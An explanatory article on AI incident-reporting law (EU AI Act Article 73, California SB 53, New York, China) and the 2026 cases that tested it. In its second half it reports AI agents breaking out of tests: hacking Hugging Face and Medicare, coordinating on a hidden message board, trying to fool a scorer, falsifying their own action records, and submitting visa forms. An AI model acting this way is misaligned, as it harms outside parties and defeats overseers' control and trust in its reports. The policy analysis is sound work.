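Other EU laws narrow the duty further. Where a sector already has equivalent reporting rules, providers of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III must report only rights infringements under Article 73. The Commission applies this to electricity, water, road traffic and much of finance, and a separate clause does the same for medical devices. If an AI system caused a power grid to fail, the operator would report it under cybersecurity and resilience law. The provider would have to file under Article 73 only if, for example, the system rationed electricity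 in a way that systematically cut off poorer areas. On this reading, the two-day limit for reporting infrastructure incidents would seldom apply to the AI systems that run infrastructure.

Cars and aircraft fall outside Article 73 because they have their own safety laws. In 2026 the EU moved machinery into the same group, but the Commission must add equivalent reporting requirements to machinery law by August 2028.

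### When the duty begins

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and some online copies of the Act still give that date. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as lifts and toys. The stated reasons were that the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready on time.

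Article 73 formally applies already, because the regulation does not postpone it by name and the amended *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the start date for any provision without its own. But the regulation does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has no systems to cover yet. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes the same view in its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, which give December 2027 and August 2028 as the start dates for incident reporting.

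Some high-risk systems may never come under the reporting duty. The Act applies to a system that was on the market before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, and a vendor can keep selling new copies of the unchanged product. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Software vendors rarely go long without updating a product, so the exemption may matter less than it seems, depending on what counts as a significant change.

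The European Commission also appears not to have issued final guidance. Its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) invited comments until 7 November 2025, and the law firm Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026. Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft after the July amendments. The draft has blanks where some examples should be.

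### A hiring tool that rejects the wrong people

The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as a high-risk use. Suppose that in 2029 a supermarket chain screens applicants with a vendor's new tool, which passes 30% of qualified men to a recruiter but only 21% of equally qualified women (these figures are invented). If 10,000 qualified women apply, the tool turns away about 900 who would have got through at the men's rate. The recruiters never see these women's applications, and the women don't know how the men fared.

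The vendor first has to decide whether it is aware of an incident. A complaint from one rejected applicant looks like an ordinary support request. The pattern shows up only when someone compares thousands of applications, and the chain may hold that data. The vendor could reasonably say that it became aware when its analysts finished an audit, months after the first complaint.

The vendor then decides whether its tool caused the gap. The cause might instead be the chain's settings or a difference between applicants that the vendor's data doesn't capture. Even if the tool is clearly biased, nobody can say which 900 women it wrongly rejected, so the test of what would have happened without the tool can show harm to the group but not to any one applicant. The vendor might also conclude that the chain used the tool for jobs it wasn't designed for and that nobody could have foreseen this, in which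 case the harm would fall outside causation as the draft describes it.

Finally, the vendor decides whether the harm is serious. The Commission gives a recruitment system that excludes candidates by gender as an example of a reportable infringement, so wrongly rejecting 900 women would presumably qualify. However, the draft gives no figure for "large scale", so a vendor whose tool wrongly rejected nine women at a small firm would have to guess whether to report it.

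If the vendor answers yes to all three, it must report to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 2 days if the same bias affected applicants in enough countries to count as a widespread infringement. If the vendor had built the tool on its own general-purpose model, it would report to the AI Office instead. The authority must inform the public bodies that protect fundamental rights, but Article 73 doesn't require anyone to tell the 900 women.

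Information can also come from the chain, which must report any serious incident it identifies, and from anyone who complains to an authority under Article 85. But both routes depend on someone outside the vendor noticing the pattern.

The outcome changes if the tool rejects people for a reason unrelated to a protected characteristic. Suppose it cannot read CVs laid out in two columns and rejects 10,000 qualified applicants. Nobody has died or lost property, and an error that doesn't discriminate between groups probably doesn't infringe a fundamental right. The vendor would have nothing to report under Article 73, although this error denied more people a chance at a job than the biased one did.

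### What critics say Article 73 misses

Article 73 does not cover near misses, because it requires a report only after one of its four kinds of harm has happened. For example, AI systems that rank emergency calls are high-risk, but if one ranked a heart attack as minor and a dispatcher caught the mistake, the provider would not have to report it, even though the next dispatcher might miss the same error. NASA collects reports of this kind of event from pilots. The EU does require such reports in cybersecurity, where NIS2, its law for important sectors, covers incidents that are capable of causing severe disruption, even if they have not caused any.

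Article 73 also excludes many widespread harms, because general chatbots and recommendation systems are not normally high-risk. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would come under Article 55, if at all. The Commission's draft applies the category of widespread infringement only to events that are already serious incidents, so the category does not extend reporting to harms spread thinly across a population.

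Another criticism, based on the three decisions in the hiring example, is that providers judge themselves. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*, an academic analysis of the procedure, questions how anyone could uniformly assess seriousness, which determines whether a report gets made. Fischer and Presta (2026) similarly write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies now decide how, when and what to report about AI systems that break out of their test environments. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, adds that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after a report. In aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board carries out such investigations.

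An authority can fine a provider that wrongly decides not to report an incident, but only if the authority finds out. The deployer's separate duty to report is probably the best safeguard, because the authority may hear about an incident from two companies with different interests. This will help less when the incident would also embarrass the deployer. For example, a supermarket chain that has been turning away qualified women may not want to draw attention to it.

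Reports will be split among authorities in 27 countries, the AI Office, and regulators of cybersecurity, finance and medical devices. National authorities must pass AI Act reports on to the Commission, which could combine them, but reports made under other laws need not identify AI as the cause. The Commission's stated aims include making high-risk systems more transparent and building public trust, but, as Mengesha and colleagues noted, nobody has a mandate to publish the reports. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found that existing frameworks define, classify and report incidents inconsistently, which limits what anyone can learn by pooling their data.

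Article 73 handles failures involving several AI systems especially badly, because each provider reports on its own system. Suppose an employer uses two screening tools from different vendors and rejects anyone either tool rejects. If both wrongly reject the same woman, each vendor can truthfully say the employer would have rejected her even without its tool. Under the Commission's main test, neither tool caused the harm. The same problem could arise when AI agents from different companies pass work to one another, and no single provider has all the logs.

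### The complaint from industry

Advisers to industry have nearly the opposite complaint. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague, and that businesses have widely criticised them for making it hard to build a reporting process. Companies can also object that 15 days is a short time to establish whether a system discriminates, and that one event can trigger several reporting duties. A provider of AI for lifts or toys may have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and product safety law. If the incident also exposed personal data, it could need a third report within 72 hours. The Commission has promised to explain later how these duties interact.

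The complaint about deadlines seems the weakest. The reporting period doesn't begin until the provider is aware of the incident, and the provider can meet the deadline with an incomplete report. NIS2 already requires companies to give an early warning within 24 hours. The complaint about duplication is fairer, though the exemptions that reduce duplication also scatter reports across different authorities.

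There is a good case for a high reporting threshold. A tool that screens a million applicants with a 2% error rate makes 20,000 errors. If each one required a report, a single vendor could overwhelm a small national authority, which has seven days to respond to each report. However, Article 73 lacks the kind of voluntary channel that Gailmard and colleagues proposed for less serious events.

Because "large scale" is vague, a cautious company may report trivial errors to be safe, while a less scrupulous one can persuade itself that its own case was too small to report. If the Commission set even a rough number, companies would know what threshold to design for, and an authority could more easily show that a company should have reported.

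### American states

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that cover developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. All three require reports of a "critical safety incident". California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
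- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

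California requires developers to report an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. Illinois's SB 315 covers the same kind of event.

The state laws apply to far fewer events than Article 73. A biased hiring tool would never qualify, and California officials said that the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's models did not qualify either. But the item on deception requires no injury, so it covers one type of near miss that Article 73 excludes. California also lets members of the public report incidents. It exempts the reports from its public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised summaries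 every year from 2027.

### China and other countries

Wei and Heim wrote that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had made incident reporting compulsory for general-purpose AI. California has since joined them. Whether China belongs on the list depends on what counts as an incident. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content, such as banned political content from a chatbot, to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. Separate rules, in force since November 2025, require network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents, in some cases within an hour. These could include a major data leak caused by an AI system. Neither set of rules creates a general duty to report harm that AI does to people, so China arguably has no equivalent of Article 73.

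Few other countries have much in place for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using information public by the end of August. Only around a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, while about two-thirds had such arrangements for spotting and monitoring signs of risk. The assessment could have missed arrangements that governments keep confidential. But 13 of the 24 were high-income countries, which tended to score better overall, so the worldwide share with incident reporting arrangements is probably below a quarter.

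## How the incidents of 2026 tested the reporting rules

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents for hacking ability when the agents, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The breach was the first serious test of the new reporting laws, and the public learned of it from the two companies rather than from a regulator.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came first, on 16 July. The company had traced the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent and informed law enforcement, but it did not know which model the agent ran on. OpenAI later gave these dates in a technical report:

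- 11–13 July: the agents break into Hugging Face.
- 17 July: OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its own data.
- 19 July: a security alert leads OpenAI to unusual activity on its own network.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacts Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them after the attack. OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible.
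- 21 July: OpenAI tells the public.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board, where agents that were supposed to work alone left each other notes. On 27 June an alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests two days later. It acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July outage had not understood that the message board existed or why it mattered. Communication within the company had broken down before any question of telling outsiders arose.

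The first public account was also incomplete. OpenAI (2026) initially described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, it explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and added that the agents had entered four accounts on four other services.

OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the research group Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents were on the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas OpenAI had said in July that the motive was to steal the answers to the test. In about 7% of the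 transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' text. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. These limits leave open what the company knew in May and June and whether it should have acted sooner. California's attorney general has announced a separate investigation.

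### Whether state law required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applied the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Only California's law was in force at the time. Three of the definition's four kinds of incident require injury, death or enormous damage, so they don't fit. The fourth concerns deception, and an incident must meet all three of its elements.

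One element requires that the model used deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information. But they may just have used every means available, and when Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's later finding about falsified transcripts makes this element easier to meet.

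The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to provoke it. OpenAI designed its test to provoke hacking inside a sealed environment and apparently never considered an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena consider this requirement arguably met.

Finally, the incident must demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they think is the hardest element to satisfy. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe. One could reply that hundreds of agents coordinating an attack without instructions is evidence of such a risk, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. Still, a company that preferred not to report could easily defend the opposite conclusion.

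California's officials reached the same conclusion. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold". METR published its findings 16 days later, but he might well have given the same answer even then because of the third element. A spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that legislators did not intend the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

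That limit is reasonable, but Arnold and Llerena point out a more serious problem with the definition. A company must decide whether its model was deceptive and what the incident implies about the risk of catastrophe before it knows whether to report, although reports are meant to help others answer those questions. Even a compulsory report needs to include little more than a date and a short summary. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

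### The dispute in the EU

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, though it is uncertain whether it had to. Fischer and Presta note that the breach arguably falls outside the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, because it caused none of the four harms listed there. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but only in non-binding guidance. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch (2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

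Harm to property looks like the most plausible ground for a duty to report under the Act's wording. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised servers and replace credentials, though it found no tampering with the public models and datasets its users rely on. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether that harm was serious.

The AI Office found OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, according to Fischer and Presta. Reuters (December 2026), citing a Bloomberg report of 4 December, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (The Next Web, October 2026). If the lawyers are right, OpenAI was not required to file its report, and the Commission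 would struggle to penalise it for omissions.

### How long the companies took

Other cases came to light in the following months. In May, Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside firm, Irregular, was testing it. In June, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthropic disclosed in October that one of its models had sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Another had been told to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications.

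The Medicare dates come from government documents that Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) set out in order. The Google dates come from The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026), and the Anthropic dates come from Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). Blank cells mark unknown information.

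| Incident | Event to detection | Detection to notifying those affected | Notification to publication | Event to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 9 days | Same day | 1 day | 10 days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days | 97 days |
| Three companies (Google) | | | | About 4 months |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | About 2 months | Up to about 2 weeks | About a week at most | 2–3 months |
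| Visa applications (Anthropic) | | | | Up to about 5 months |

The Hugging Face figures cover the time from the start of the intrusion to the day OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. This was by far the fastest of the five cases, and the only one in which the victim is known to have noticed the attack and announced it first.

Reporting was much slower in the Australian case. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. The public heard about the breach when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese raised it in New York, so the government was responsible for some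 of the delay in the last two weeks before disclosure.

Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* that OpenAI told Fortune it hadn't notified Australia for three months because it didn't know about the breach. That explains at most 54 days of the 83-day delay. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), and Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

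Less is known about Google. Fischer and Presta write that the company waited nearly two months to tell the public about the hacks, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. The hacks happened in May and became public on 18 September, so the two months presumably start from when Google found out.

In both incidents where the delay lasted months and the length of each stage is known, detection was the longest stage. Legal deadlines don't shorten detection, because they start when a company discovers an incident. If OpenAI had been required to tell the victim within 72 hours, Australia would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September, but the 54 days before discovery would have stayed the same. The American state laws wouldn't have guaranteed even that earlier notice, because they require companies to report to a state agency, not to the owner of the hacked system.

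Detection seems to have become faster because one company's disclosure prompted others to look. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) described Google as one of the last AI labs without a disclosed lapse. All the events in the table happened between May and August, so the wave of disclosures in the autumn doesn't show that agents were misbehaving more often by then. Other events may still be missing. Mission Local cites a September Reuters report that linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May, an incident nobody had disclosed.

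### What the cases changed

In early October, according to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force told developers to report incidents at once and repair any damage promptly. It later put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The demand's legal force is uncertain because, as Fischer and Presta note, no US federal law clearly requires companies to report that an AI agent has broken out.

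In the same month three federal agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Hoefer describes two definitions in the document:

- A control incident is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. It counts even if it affects nobody outside the company.
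- A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

These definitions avoid most of the difficulty in the state laws because nobody has to decide whether the agent was deceptive or how close the incident came to catastrophe. The unauthorised internet access that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May would probably have counted as a control incident, more than six weeks before the breach of Hugging Face. The agencies also ask companies to keep logs that are hard to tamper with, investigate root causes and strengthen controls before restarting a system. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.

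The definition of a control incident excludes cases in which an attacker directs the agent, for example by hiding a command in a web page. The exclusion makes sense for choosing a remedy but may be hard to apply early on. Hugging Face knew within days that an AI agent had attacked it, but still could not tell whether a person had sent the agent.

The practices are still voluntary. In September, GovAI recommended mandatory reporting on many of the same matters. Most of its seven recommendations correspond to a problem in the Hugging Face case or its investigation.

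| GovAI's recommendation | In the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | An agent tried and failed to get internet access on 8 May |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The main model was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious events | OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it |
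| Specify which data developers must preserve | The investigators' data lacked a small fraction of the agents' messages |
| Pilot legal protection for candid early reports | METR worried that its work might deter companies from inviting investigators |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | Agents found new ways around OpenAI's repairs within days |

The first recommendation would need a threshold. Arnold and Llerena quote an earlier METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If every attempt counted as a near miss, developers would send regulators more reports than anyone could read. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events likely to change what governments or the public believe about the risks, such as an unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. Companies could report most of these periodically, with a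 short notice first if they were still containing the problem. Arnold and Llerena also warn that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, companies have a reason to assess less, so the law should set a minimum standard for assessments.

Independent investigation would probably add more than a shorter reporting deadline. OpenAI reported to the public within a day of identifying its role, but outsiders revised its account of why the agents attacked. They could not investigate the missed warnings, which another developer would most need to understand.

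### What wider rules would still miss

All five cases in the table arose while companies or their contractors were training or testing models. Rules that apply only once a product is on the market, such as Article 73, would not cover any of them. That is a strong argument for extending reporting to internal use, as GovAI and Arnold and Llerena propose.

OpenAI reviewed only its own training and evaluation runs, so its findings don't show that most incidents happen in testing. Testing seems riskier per run, because companies switch off safeguards to measure what a model can do. In the same hacking test, OpenAI found that using ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. But if customers run a hundred times as many agents as companies run in testing, a rate a hundred times lower would produce just as many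 incidents.

Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that the focus on frontier developers leaves out much of the use of AI agents. New York's RAISE Act defines frontier models by the money and computing power used to train them. Matias and Zhang would instead look at how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. By early 2026, hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools were already in circulation, and half of the downloaded agents were meant to run in unconstrained environments. Muse, a consumer agent system that Meta launched in September, quickly passed four million users.

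Matias and Zhang are also concerned about open models, which anyone can download and run. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated a computer worm, powered by such models, that changed its strategy as it spread between devices. The developer of an open model can't see what people do with it, so few incidents would be reported if only developers had to report them. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole chain of companies that distribute and use a model.

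Hugging Face and OpenAI could match their evidence because OpenAI had kept records of what its agents took. If someone had instead run an open model on rented computers, Hugging Face would still have had its own logs, but there might have been no developer with matching records. Hugging Face's report would then have been the main source, perhaps supported by records from the firm that rented out the computers.

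Combining the two reforms would still leave gaps. Reporting duties depend on somebody noticing the incident, and Services Australia learned about the breach of its portal from OpenAI. If a careless user had been running the agent on an open model, probably nobody would have told the agency. People who use open models to commit crimes won't report themselves either, whatever the law requires of the supply chain.

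Both reforms also focus on powerful models and on agents that act unexpectedly, but many ordinary AI systems do harm while working within their permissions. The hiring tool that cannot read CVs in two columns is neither a frontier model nor an agent, and it doesn't bypass any safeguard when it rejects 10,000 qualified people. Its vendor could comply with every rule proposed after the summer of 2026 without reporting the rejections.
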